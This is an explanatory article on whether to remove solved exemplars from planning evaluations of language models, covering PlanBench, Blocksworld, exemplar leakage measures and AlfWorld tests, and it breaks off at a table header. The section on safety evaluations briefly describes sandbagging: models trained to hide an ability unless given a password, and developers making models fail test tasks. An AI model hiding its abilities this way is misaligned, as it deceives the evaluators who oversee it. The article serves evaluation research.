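# Removing In-Context Exemplars from Planning Evaluations of Language Models

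## How planning tests are built and where exemplars enter

A planning evaluation tests whether a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) can find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a given goal. The evaluator describes the situation, the available actions and the goal in a prompt, which is the text given to the model. The model writes a plan, and another program checks it. Most of the problems are small puzzles, such as restacking blocks or moving parcels between cities, because a program can determine whether a plan solves them.

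In many planning tests, the prompt includes one or more solved problems, called exemplars, before the query, which is the problem the model must solve. Exemplars show the model what an answer looks like and may also show it how to find one. Removing them only requires deleting a few lines, but it can change the model's score for reasons unrelated to planning.

### A planning problem

Most of the tests use classical planning. The world consists of objects and facts about them that are either true or false. Nothing is random or hidden, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the planner can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end.

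Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, write such a problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩. D is the domain, which fixes the kinds of objects and the action rules. I is the initial state and G the goal, and adding these two to a domain gives a particular instance. The rest of the definition is short. Let pre(a) be the preconditions of an action a, add(a) the facts it makes true and del(a) the facts it makes false. The action is legal in a state s only if s contains all of pre(a), and performing it produces the new state

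s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions of any length. It solves the instance if each action is legal when it is taken and the last state contains every fact in G.

The standard toy domain, Blocksworld, has blocks, a table, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand has four actions: *pick up* takes a block from the table, *put down* returns it there, *stack* places the held block on another block, and *unstack* lifts a block off another. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. The hand can lift only clear blocks and can stack only onto clear blocks.

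In the planning problem known as the Sussman anomaly, block C starts on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The problem is slightly harder than it looks because achieving either half of the goal first interferes with the other. A planner that stacks A on B first must take A off again before it can put B on C, while one that puts B on C straight away leaves A under both blocks. The shortest plan has six actions, since all three blocks must move and each move takes two actions.

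| Step | Action | What must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | hand holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
| 2 | put down C | hand holds C | A, B and C on the table, all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up B | B on the table, B clear, hand empty | hand holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
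| 4 | stack B on C | hand holds B, C clear | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty | hand holds A; B on C; C on the table; B clear |
| 6 | stack A on B | hand holds A, B clear | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; hand empty |

Each entry in the third column appears in the state one row up, so every action is legal. The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is correct.

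### How a program marks the answer

Evaluators leave this checking to a plan validator, a program that executes a plan step by step and reports whether every action is legal and the goal is reached. The one that PlanBench relies on is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. VAL reads domains and instances in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal notation for planning problems, which dates from 1998. In PDDL the *unstack* action looks like this:

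```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders. For step 1 of the plan, the validator replaces ?x with C and ?y with A, checks the three preconditions against the current state, and then adds and deletes facts as the effects specify.

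A plan can fail this check in two ways. If it opens with "pick up A", it fails at once because C is on top of A. If it stops after step 4, it fails because A is still on the table, even though every action is legal. The ordinary form of the test gives no partial credit, but a plan with unnecessary actions can still pass. In a sample that Valmeekam and colleagues print, GPT-4 moved a block unnecessarily and used six actions where a planning program had used four, and the answer counted as a success.

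This exactness is the main attraction of such puzzles. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, explains the problem with everyday tasks like moving things around a kitchen. These tasks have no agreed model of the world, so human judges tend to give the benefit of the doubt to a plan that sounds plausible, even if no one could carry it out.

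VAL needs PDDL, but in most of these tests the model writes English, so software has to turn "put down the blue block" into `(put-down blue)`. PlanBench does this by expecting one action per line and matching each line against a template, or by treating the verb as the action and the nouns as the objects. The software may fail to read an answer in another layout, even if the plan is perfect. This is a format error, and the two versions of the study handle it differently. In the earlier one, the researchers left out any instance from which they could not extract a plan, while PlanBench counts it as incorrect. Under the PlanBench rule, anything that teaches the model the expected layout, as exemplars do very well, raises the score.

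### The same query with and without an exemplar

A test prompt can have four parts: the rules of the domain, instructions about the output, exemplars, and the query. Without an exemplar, a prompt for the three-block instance might read:

```
RULES
You move blocks with one hand, and it can hold a single block.
pick up X: X is on the table, nothing is on X, your hand is empty.
put down X: you are holding X. It goes on the table.
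stack X on Y: you are holding X, and nothing is on Y.
unstack X from Y: X is on Y, nothing is on X, your hand is empty.
```

OUTPUT
List the actions in order, one per line. Write nothing else.

PROBLEM
C is on A. A and B are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: A is on B and B is on C.
Plan:
```

To get the version with an exemplar, the evaluator inserts these lines just before the problem:

```
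PROBLEM
E is on D. D and F are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: D is on E.
Plan:
unstack E from D
put down E
pick up D
stack D on E
```

The extra lines set the format of the answer. They also show how to free a block that has another on top of it, which is how the plan for the query begins.

The names for these prompts come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. In that paper, a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. Few-shot now tends to mean a handful of examples, and many-shot means dozens to hundreds. The exemplar effect is a model's score with exemplars minus its score without them on the same queries, so it is negative when the model does better without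 them.

Exemplars also differ in how much they show. The one above gives only the finished plan, while a chain-of-thought exemplar also shows the reasoning steps, for instance that E sits on D, so D is not clear and E has to come off first. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook since revised, describes chain-of-thought prompting with worked demonstrations and also a version without them, in which the evaluator adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" and the model produces its own reasoning. Whether a prompt is zero-shot or few-shot therefore doesn't determine whether it includes or asks for reasoning.

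Real tests do not always keep the four parts this separate. PlanBench's one-shot Blocksworld prompt has no output instructions. Its exemplar shows the format instead, with a plan set between markers that the model should reproduce. The zero-shot prompt ends with the request "Just give the actions in the plan." The two prompts therefore differ in their output instructions as well as in whether they include an exemplar.

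Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues (2022), in *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, went further and left out the rules for what each action requires and does. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 18 domains. Each prompt contained two small solved problems in PDDL followed by a new one. The model had to infer the rules from the two solutions and whatever the English names suggested. An evaluator can't simply delete the exemplars from such a prompt, because nothing left in it would name the actions.

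### PlanBench and its disguised versions

PlanBench is the test that comes up most often in arguments about exemplars. A group at Arizona State University first released it in 2022, using the kinds of domains on which the International Planning Competition tests planning programs. The 2023 version has about 26,250 prompts covering eight abilities, including checking someone else's plan and replanning after an unexpected change. Its core task is generating plans for 600 Blocksworld instances. Each has three to five blocks and, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), needs between 2 and 16 steps. A conventional program can solve these easily by searching every possible state. There are only 22 states for three blocks and 866 for five, counting every arrangement of the blocks with the hand empty or full.

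Valmeekam and colleagues built each of PlanBench's eight tests around a domain description, some sample answers and a new instance, and for plan generation they reported results with one exemplar. The project's later leaderboard, on its code page *LLMs and Planning*, lists results for zero-shot prompts. Two PlanBench figures for the same model may therefore come from different prompts. For many models these figures differ, and sometimes the model scores higher without an exemplar.

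The benchmark also includes obfuscated domains, in which unrelated words or random strings replace the names while the rules stay the same. The reason for them is that words like "block" and "stack" connect the puzzle to a great deal of text that the model met in training. A model might produce a good plan from those associations without working through the rules. For a planning program the disguise makes no difference, since it uses only the rules. In Mystery Blocksworld the replacements are ordinary but misleading words:

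| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up A | attack A |
| put down A | succumb A |
| stack A on B | overcome A from B |
| unstack A from B | feast A from B |
| A is clear | province A |
| A is on the table | planet A |
| A is on B | A craves B |
| the hand holds A | pain A |
| the hand is empty | harmony |

The six-action plan becomes feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. It is the same plan, and a reader who has only the right-hand column can still verify it with some patience.

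Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues worried that Mystery Blocksworld's substitute names might be in the training data, so they created Randomized Mystery Blocksworld, which uses random strings instead. For example, *unstack* became "wio5amhq7814n006". The leaderboard now covers 600 instances of each of the three versions and 110 larger Blocksworld problems in PDDL.

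### Where few-shot testing came from

Planning tests inherited exemplars from earlier ways of prompting language models. The first large language models, now called base models, had learned only to continue text. A base model given only an instruction may well continue with another instruction, as if it were writing a list of exercises, but after several solved problems and an unsolved one, the natural continuation is a solution. This made the few-shot prompt the practical way to get such a model to attempt a task at all. Brown and colleagues also called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person can find it hard to tell what format an answer should take without seeing an example.

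Then developers began training models to follow instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suspected that GPT-3 did poorly without exemplars partly because a bare question looks unlike the text it had trained on. They further trained a model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as plain-language instructions, which substantially improved its zero-shot performance on new kinds of task. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the same mismatch between predicting the next word of a web page and doing what a user asks. They had people write example answers and rank GPT-3's outputs, and trained GPT-3 on both. Human judges preferred the new model's answers even to those of the original GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions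 better.

After that, the original reason for exemplars was much weaker. OpenAI's evaluation library, *simple evals*, describes few-shot prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and from models that were worse at following instructions. It favours zero-shot prompts that leave room for reasoning, on the grounds that these are closer to how people use the models, though its results table still labels one reading test "3-shot".

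Planning research still uses few-shot exemplars. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) covers eleven recent open models on 1,040 planning questions, and the two conditions that use an ordinary prompt both include few-shot examples. One set shows only final answers, to encourage the model to answer directly, and the other also shows the reasoning. It is reasonable to use exemplars this way, to control how the model responds. The older reason for including them also still partly applies. When Wei and colleagues gave exemplars to their instruction-trained model, performance improved further, most of all on tasks with large or complicated outputs, and they suggested that the exemplars clarified the output format. Plans written in a fixed notation are also outputs of this kind.

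Still, an exemplar that specifies the output format necessarily shows a solution too. In the sample prompt printed in PlanBench, the exemplar's plan is to unstack, put down, pick up and stack. The shortest plan for the query uses the same four actions in the same order, with different colours. A model could therefore get the same score by planning or by copying the exemplar's plan and changing the colours.

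## Deciding what the score is meant to measure

Whether it matters that a model copied the exemplar's plan depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A delivery company choosing a model to plan its routes may only care that the plans work, while a researcher asking whether language models can plan at all needs to know where the plans came from. Official guidance is to settle this before choosing a prompt. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define in advance exactly which ability the test should measure, and to measure separately any component that could be confused with it. NIST, the US standards agency, also puts objectives first in the draft guidance it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*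 (2026).

### Three quantities behind one score

A planning score can measure three things. Planning from rules means finding a plan when the prompt describes the domain and the instance but shows no solved problems. Learning from demonstrations means getting better at planning after seeing solved problems. Best performance is the highest score the model can achieve across all possible prompts.

Let S(k) be the share of queries a model solves when the prompt contains the rules, the output instructions and k exemplars. S(0) measures planning from rules. The exemplar effect, S(k) − S(0), and how it changes as k grows measure learning from demonstrations. Best performance is the largest share the model solves with any prompt, including prompts with other wording or exemplars, so it is at least as high as S(k) for every k.

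Papers often report S(k) for a single value of k, as PlanBench did with S(1). That score combines what the model could already do with what the exemplars contributed, so it measures neither separately, and it is only a lower bound on best performance. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) tested two models on Blocksworld. With one exemplar, GPT-4 Turbo solved almost nothing and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35%. With many more exemplars, they peaked at 43% and about 48%, respectively. Someone who saw only the peak scores would think the two models were much alike.

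| What the evaluator wants to know | Prompt to use | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model plan from the rules alone? | Rules, output instructions and query, with no exemplar | The zero-shot score |
| How well does it learn to plan from demonstrations? | The same prompt with zero, one and more exemplars | The change in score as the number of exemplars grows |
| How well could it plan with the best available prompt? | Whichever prompt does best on separate tuning problems, with or without exemplars | That prompt's score on fresh problems |

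### The case for removing exemplars

The argument for removal is about planning from rules. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exemplars carry information about how to solve the queries.
2. A model can use that information to produce correct plans without planning.
3. Therefore, a score with exemplars does not isolate planning.

Premise 1 is true of some prompts, such as the PlanBench sample in which the exemplar and the query need the same four actions in the same order. But exemplars also show the output format, and chain-of-thought exemplars prompt the model to write out its reasoning, which may help regardless of what the exemplars contain.

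Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, have results that separate these effects on two simple tasks outside planning. One asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people have flipped it or left it alone. The other asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was as follows:

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters |
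|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | 56.4% | 10.0% |
| No exemplar, plus "let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% |
| Exemplars with correct reasoning | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Exemplars with incorrect reasoning | 96.8% | 48.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from getting the model to reason in writing. A single phrase prompted this about as well as the exemplars did, and exemplars with wrong reasoning worked almost as well as those with correct reasoning. So the exemplars didn't raise accuracy from 10% to 51% by giving away the method. For newer models, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that exemplars mainly align the output format and seldom raise scores on reasoning tests above the zero-shot level. A gain from exemplars therefore doesn't establish premise 1, which needs to be checked for each prompt.

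The evidence for premise 2 comes from planning itself. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on very easy Blocksworld instances, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. Solving them only requires reading the goal and stacking the blocks from the bottom up. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such instances without exemplars. It solved 59.3% when the prompt contained exemplars of exactly this kind with the reasoning written out, but only 8.8% when the same kind of exemplars showed just the finished plans, so nearly all of the improvement came from explaining the method.

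Another prompt in the same experiment demonstrated a method that works for every Blocksworld instance: take all the towers apart onto the table, then build the goal. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the single-tower instances with this prompt. The paper's claim that only the most specific exemplars kept anything near the full gain seems too strong given this result. Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method, at 37.1% against 24.5%.

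Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a procedure. Bohnet and colleagues dispute this and report that models do generalise from exemplars. Neither conclusion undermines Premise 2. Someone who follows the take-apart-and-rebuild method must keep track of the blocks, but never has to compare plans or decide which goal to achieve first, because the person who wrote the exemplar has already done that. If planning means finding the sequence of actions, a model that has fully learned a demonstrated method can score well while doing little planning.

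The conclusion therefore follows for any prompt of which both premises are true, but a score that doesn't isolate planning may still reflect a lot of it. A reason to distrust the few-shot score is also not enough reason to trust the zero-shot one. To trust that score, the evaluator must also assume that deleting the exemplars removes the giveaway and changes nothing else. Otherwise, the score could be too high because the model remembers the take-apart-and-rebuild method from its training data and so has the same help as before, or too low because the model plans correctly but loses marks for format errors.

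### The case for keeping them

One objection is that learning from examples is itself a useful ability. Bohnet and colleagues treat it as one, which they call "in-context planning", where the model must understand a task from a limited number of examples and then write a whole plan without checking each move. Brown and colleagues likewise presented zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts as different problem settings to compare, rather than as competing alternatives. They thought one-shot prompts, or sometimes zero-shot ones, gave the fairest comparison with people, since people often get one demonstration with their instructions.

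This is right, but it supports measuring the learning, not just reporting a few-shot score. That requires the zero-shot score as a starting point. Even the difference between the two scores is ambiguous. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises one from its training. Blocksworld has been a textbook puzzle for decades, so an exemplar may do little more than help the model recognise it.

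Another objection is that an unaided prompt may understate what a model can do. People who make this point sometimes cite *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes the results of standard prompting as only a lower bound on what large models can do. But the standard prompt in that paper already contained exemplars, each a question with its answer. Adding the reasoning to those exemplars more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of school mathematics problems. The remark compares two kinds of few-shot prompt, so it isn't direct evidence about zero-shot prompts.

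The same logic applies to zero-shot prompts. Any prompt's score is a lower bound on a model's best performance, so a model that fails without exemplars may succeed with them. That is enough reason to include exemplars when measuring best performance, but not when measuring the ability to plan from rules, because a prompt that supplies a method no longer tests that ability. A badly worded zero-shot prompt can also hide the ability to plan from rules. Evaluators can fix this without adding a solved problem, for instance by clarifying the rules, describing the output format in words, and giving the model room to reason.

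Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools or training, to get a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that elicitation should bring out an ability to the level that matters for what is being measured, which need not be the upper limit of what the model can do. On this view, a researcher can forbid exemplars and still elicit thoroughly by looking for the best prompt that contains none.

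The practical objection to removing exemplars is that developers often give them to real agents. Wei and colleagues include one in which a user asks a robot, "How would you bring me something that isn't a fruit?" The exemplar contains an explanation that an energy bar would do, followed by a list of actions: find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user, hand it over, finish. If a robot will run with such exemplars in its prompt, a test without them measures a different system from the one people will use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that test conditions approximate those of real use.

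That recommendation also applies to how closely the queries resemble the exemplars. A benchmark's exemplars and queries often come from the same generator and differ only in their details, but the robot's owner may ask for something quite unlike fetching a snack. To predict how the robot will perform, an evaluator should keep the exemplars the robot will have in use and test it on requests that differ from them as much as real requests will.

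### When the exemplars define the task

The exemplars discussed so far illustrate a task that the prompt also states in words, but in some tests the exemplars alone define the task. The best-known case is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some transformation, and then a new "before" grid. The model has to infer the transformation from the pairs and apply it to the new grid. No text states the rule, so without the pairs the model has no way to tell what the task is.

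An exemplar can illustrate an instruction or serve as the instruction itself, depending on the text around it. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 remove random symbols from the inside of words, with and without a sentence describing the task. A pair such as "c.a!t" and "cat" illustrates the description when there is one and serves as the instruction when there isn't. Accuracy rose when the researchers added either the description or more examples, as one would expect if both conveyed some of the same information.

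Silver and colleagues' planning prompts for Codex resemble ARC tasks because they omit the action rules, which the model must infer from two solved problems. The exemplars could be removed if the prompt stated the rules, but the test would then measure only the model's ability to plan with the rules, and no longer its ability to infer them.

The exemplar in PlanBench's one-shot Blocksworld prompt only illustrates the puzzle, but it defines the answer format. To find out what a prompt's exemplars define, an evaluator can read the prompt without them and note what a competent person would have to guess about what counts as a correct answer.

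### Why a safety evaluator may keep exemplars

A safety evaluator usually asks whether a model could do something dangerous, such as plan a break-in to a computer network, if someone tried to make it. Answering "no" is a claim about every prompt an attacker might write, including prompts that contain solved examples, so a zero-shot failure is weak evidence for that answer. This evaluator wants to measure the model's best performance, because underestimating it is the worse mistake.

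The UK government's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. It lists techniques such as careful prompts, external tools and choosing the best of several answers, and it cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers who sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a fictional developer, draws mainly on the same part of the code.

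Earlier guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explain the reasoning more fully. They give three reasons to test what a model could do with some improvement as well as what it can do now. People may modify a model that is stolen or openly released. Users of a popular model will try a great many prompts. And a developer could adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, a trick that active elicitation makes harder.

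The evaluator still cannot use just any exemplar. METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and unrelated to ability, from "real" ones. The evaluator should fix spurious failures, such as not following simple formatting, even when they appear in the final test. Real failures include lacking a hint that applies only to a particular task. Evaluators may try to train or prompt these away on practice tasks, but must leave any that remain in the final test. By this standard, an exemplar may teach the output layout at any stage but may not reveal the trick to a test problem. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses that it has not tested in a full evaluation, but the distinction is sensible for exemplars.

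The choice of exemplars also depends on the likely attacker. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. Writing a good exemplar can take expertise, since the author has to solve a similar problem first. A test of what amateurs could do with the model should include examples that anyone could find online, but examples that only a specialist could write would exaggerate the danger from amateurs and are better suited to a test of what specialists could do.

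Exemplars are also far from the strongest way to bring out a model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning, or further training on the task, worked best. Where fine-tuning is impossible, the paper recommends combining exemplars with prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer. No form of prompting worked on models whose ability had been hidden with a method called circuit-breaking. A model that fails with exemplars may therefore still have the ability.

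Exemplars can even hide some of a model's capability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* raises the possibility that a model might do better with its own strategies, even inhuman ones, than by imitating human demonstrations. The paper raises this about fine-tuning, but a prompt full of human-written plans could plausibly have the same effect. A safety evaluator should therefore try prompts with and without exemplars and keep whichever does better.

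Choosing the best prompt on the same problems used for the final score would inflate that score, because some prompts do well by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of the problems for tuning and holding back 20–30% for the reported score, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld instances, that would leave 120 to 180 for the final test. The exemplars also have to come from the tuning problems, since an exemplar from the final set would give the model the full solution to one of the test problems.

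## Finding out what the exemplars give away

Before removing the exemplars from a planning test, an evaluator needs to know what they contribute. They provide some information that the prompt must then supply in another way, such as the layout of the answer. They also give away parts of the solution that the model should find for itself. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can compare the exemplars with the queries, or alter the exemplars and see how the score changes.

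### What an exemplar can reveal

Even a short exemplar reveals several things. The one in the sample prompt started with block E on block D and gave four actions for putting D on E. It illustrates the first four rows of the table below. The last two rows use AlfWorld, a text game in which the model does household chores by typing commands and can't see an object until it goes to where the object is.

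| What the exemplar reveals | Example | Does it do some of the planning? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | One action per line, without numbers | No |
| Legal action names | "unstack E from D", and not "take E off D" | No |
| Order of actions | Move the upper block away before lifting the lower one | Yes |
| Likely plan length | The plan ends after four actions | A little, if the queries need about as many |
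| Search strategy | Look in the cabinets one at a time until the object turns up | Yes |
| Shared objects or goals | The exemplar puts a spray bottle on the toilet, and the query asks for a soap bottle there | Yes, if the same steps work for both |

Action names are not part of planning, but they can matter a great deal. If a game accepts only "take", a model that types "grab" will fail however good its plan is. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that listing the valid actions in the prompt changed the success rate by roughly 10–20% in AlfWorld and in ScienceWorld, a similar game about simple science experiments.

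Exemplars can also teach a general procedure, like taking every tower apart and rebuilding, but detecting that takes a different kind of test.

### Comparing the exemplar's plan with the query's

The order of actions is the easiest of these to measure, because a plan is a list. The six-action plan for the three-block query was to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

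Suppose the prompt contains this exemplar:

```
PROBLEM
F is on D. D and E are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: D is on E and E is on F.
Plan:
unstack F from D
put down F
pick up E
stack E on F
pick up D
stack D on E
```

Changing D, E and F to A, B and C turns the exemplar into the query followed by its answer, so a model could score full marks by substituting three letters.

The next exemplar has the same goal but only builds a tower from the table:

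```
PROBLEM
D, E and F are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: D is on E and E is on F.
Plan:
pick up E
stack E on F
pick up D
stack D on E
```

One way to compare two plans is to ignore the blocks and find the longest common subsequence of their action names. This is the longest list of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. The renamed exemplar shares all 6 of the query's actions, and the tower exemplar shares 4.

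The two missing actions, unstacking C and putting it down, make this query tricky. A model that copies the tower plan skips them and leaves A stuck under both other blocks. But the tower exemplar still helps, since it shows that B has to go on C before A goes on B.

Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, use a stricter measure. They look for the longest run of consecutive actions that two plans share, and adjust for the lengths of the plans. If the plans have m and n actions and the longest shared run has r, the similarity is

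r² / (m × n).

The renamed exemplar scores 6² / (6 × 6) = 1.00 and the tower exemplar scores 4² / (4 × 6) = 0.67. In both cases the shared actions are consecutive, so the run is as long as the common subsequence. The run can also be shorter. Suppose an exemplar starts with E on D and moves E directly onto F before putting D on top. Its actions are unstack, stack, pick up, stack. All four occur in the query's plan in that order, but the longest run has only three, so the similarity is 3² / (4 × 6) = 0.38.

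Both measures leave out which block each action applies to, which can mislead an evaluator. Zhao and colleagues print a sample Blocksworld problem in which b4 starts on b1, b2 starts on b3, and the goal is a single tower with b4 on b1, b1 on b2 and b2 on b3. Its plan happens to have the same six action names, in the same order, as the plan for the three-block query, so its similarity to the query is 1.00. But copying the plan doesn't solve the query. The only block the hand can unstack in the query is C, so C has to replace b4 and A has to replace b1. The copied plan then ends with C on A and A on B, when B should be on C.

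| Exemplar | Longest common subsequence | Longest shared run | Similarity | Does the renamed plan solve the query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem with other letters | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Tower built from the table | 4 of 6 | 4 | 0.67 | No |
| Upper block moved directly onto F | 4 of 6 | 3 | 0.38 | No |
| Zhao and colleagues' four-block sample | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1.00 | No |

The last column is worth computing for every query, and a plan validator makes this easy. The evaluator tries every way of renaming the exemplar's blocks as the query's blocks and runs each resulting plan through the validator. Three blocks allow 6 renamings and five allow 120. The share of queries that at least one renaming solves is the highest score that pure copying could achieve.

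A similarity score also needs a baseline, because even unrelated Blocksworld plans overlap a lot. Every plan alternates between lifting a block and placing it, and there are only two actions of each sort. The useful baseline is the score for pairs of problems drawn at random from the same generator.

### What similar plans are worth

Zhao and colleagues were trying to raise scores, but their results also tell an evaluator how much the choice of exemplars can matter. Their method, GRASE-DC, picks exemplars whose plans resemble the query's plan. The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows the query's plan in advance, so they have the model guess it:

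1. Put randomly chosen exemplars in the prompt and let the model write a first plan, which may be wrong.
2. Score every candidate exemplar by the similarity between its plan and this first attempt.
3. Discard candidates that score less than one standard deviation above the average.
4. Keep the very closest ones, sort the rest into clusters of similar plans, and take at most two from each cluster to avoid near-duplicates.
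5. Ask the model again with the exemplars that remain, usually between 7 and 20.

They tested this mainly on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 300 queries in each domain. For comparison, they also chose exemplars in three other ways: at random, by how many words their descriptions shared with the query's, and by similarity to a known correct plan. The last isn't available in practice but shows what a good guess at the plan could achieve. The table gives each method's best result over the numbers of exemplars they tried.

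| Domain | Random | Similar description | GRASE-DC | Similar to a known correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 43% | 41% | 59.3% | 67% |
| Minigrid (a robot moving between rooms) | 58% | 49% | 62.7% | 75% |
| Tetris (moving pieces around a grid) | 5.7% | 7% | 43.7% | 47% |
| Logistics (parcels, trucks and planes) | 20.7% | 38.7% | 37% | 40% |

The paper reports a gain over random exemplars of up to about 11 to 40 points. Compared with the best random result in each domain, the gain ranges from about 5 points in Minigrid to 38 in Tetris.

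The column for similar descriptions shows that reading the problems side by side is an unreliable way to check for leaks. In Blocksworld and Minigrid, exemplars with descriptions similar to the query's led to slightly worse results than random ones. Two problems whose descriptions differ by a single word can need completely different plans, for instance when one goal is to put the top block of a tall pile on the table and the other is to put the bottom block there. Over a sample of problem pairs, the correlation between shared words and similar plans was only 0.17. Logistics is the exception because its objects largely determine the actions. With a plane and two airports, for example, the only thing to do is fly from one to the other.

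The choice of exemplar matters even when there is only one. On Blocksworld, Gemini solved 25% of queries when given the exemplar whose description was most similar to the query's, 36% with a random exemplar, and 50.7% with the exemplar whose plan was closest to the model's first attempt. Exemplars can also give away a lot when they are much smaller than the queries. With exemplars of 3 to 7 blocks and queries of 8 to 20, the best result was 16% with random exemplars and 40.7% with GRASE-DC.

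One result counts against the idea that the model was copying. A single exemplar worked better when it was chosen for its similarity to the model's own first attempt than to a known correct plan (50.7% against 43%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that most queries have several correct plans, and that Gemini's attempt was often close to one of them but contained a mistake, such as omitting the step of putting down a block. An exemplar similar to that attempt helped the model avoid the mistake. If so, the exemplar corrected a plan that the model had largely produced itself, rather than supplying one.

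The experiments also have no condition without exemplars, so they show how much the choice of exemplars matters but not how Gemini would have done with none.

Some versions of the method also use the plan validator to identify the queries the model got wrong and retry only those. This raises the Blocksworld score to 80%. Part of that gain comes from the extra attempts, since the score with random exemplars also rose with retries, from 43% to 59%. In a test of planning, this set-up also gives away whether the model's last answer was right.

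### Swapping the exemplars in AlfWorld

ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action. They divided the chores in AlfWorld into six types: put, clean, heat, cool, examine (look at an object under a lamp) and put two. Each prompt contained two exemplars of the same type as the query. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked how much of ReAct's success depended on this matching. They later published a revised version with more models, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025).

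They kept the queries and the game as they were and changed only the exemplars:

- *Both swapped*: both exemplars come from another type of chore.
- *One swapped*: one exemplar comes from another type and the other still matches.
- *All types*: there are six exemplars, one of each type, with the matching one last.
- *Synonyms*: the exemplars use other names for objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet".
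- *New goal place*: the exemplars' goal locations differ from those in the queries, and their plans include some pointless repetition.
- *Shortest plan*: the exemplars go straight to the object without searching.

The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games for each version, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60, to save money. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
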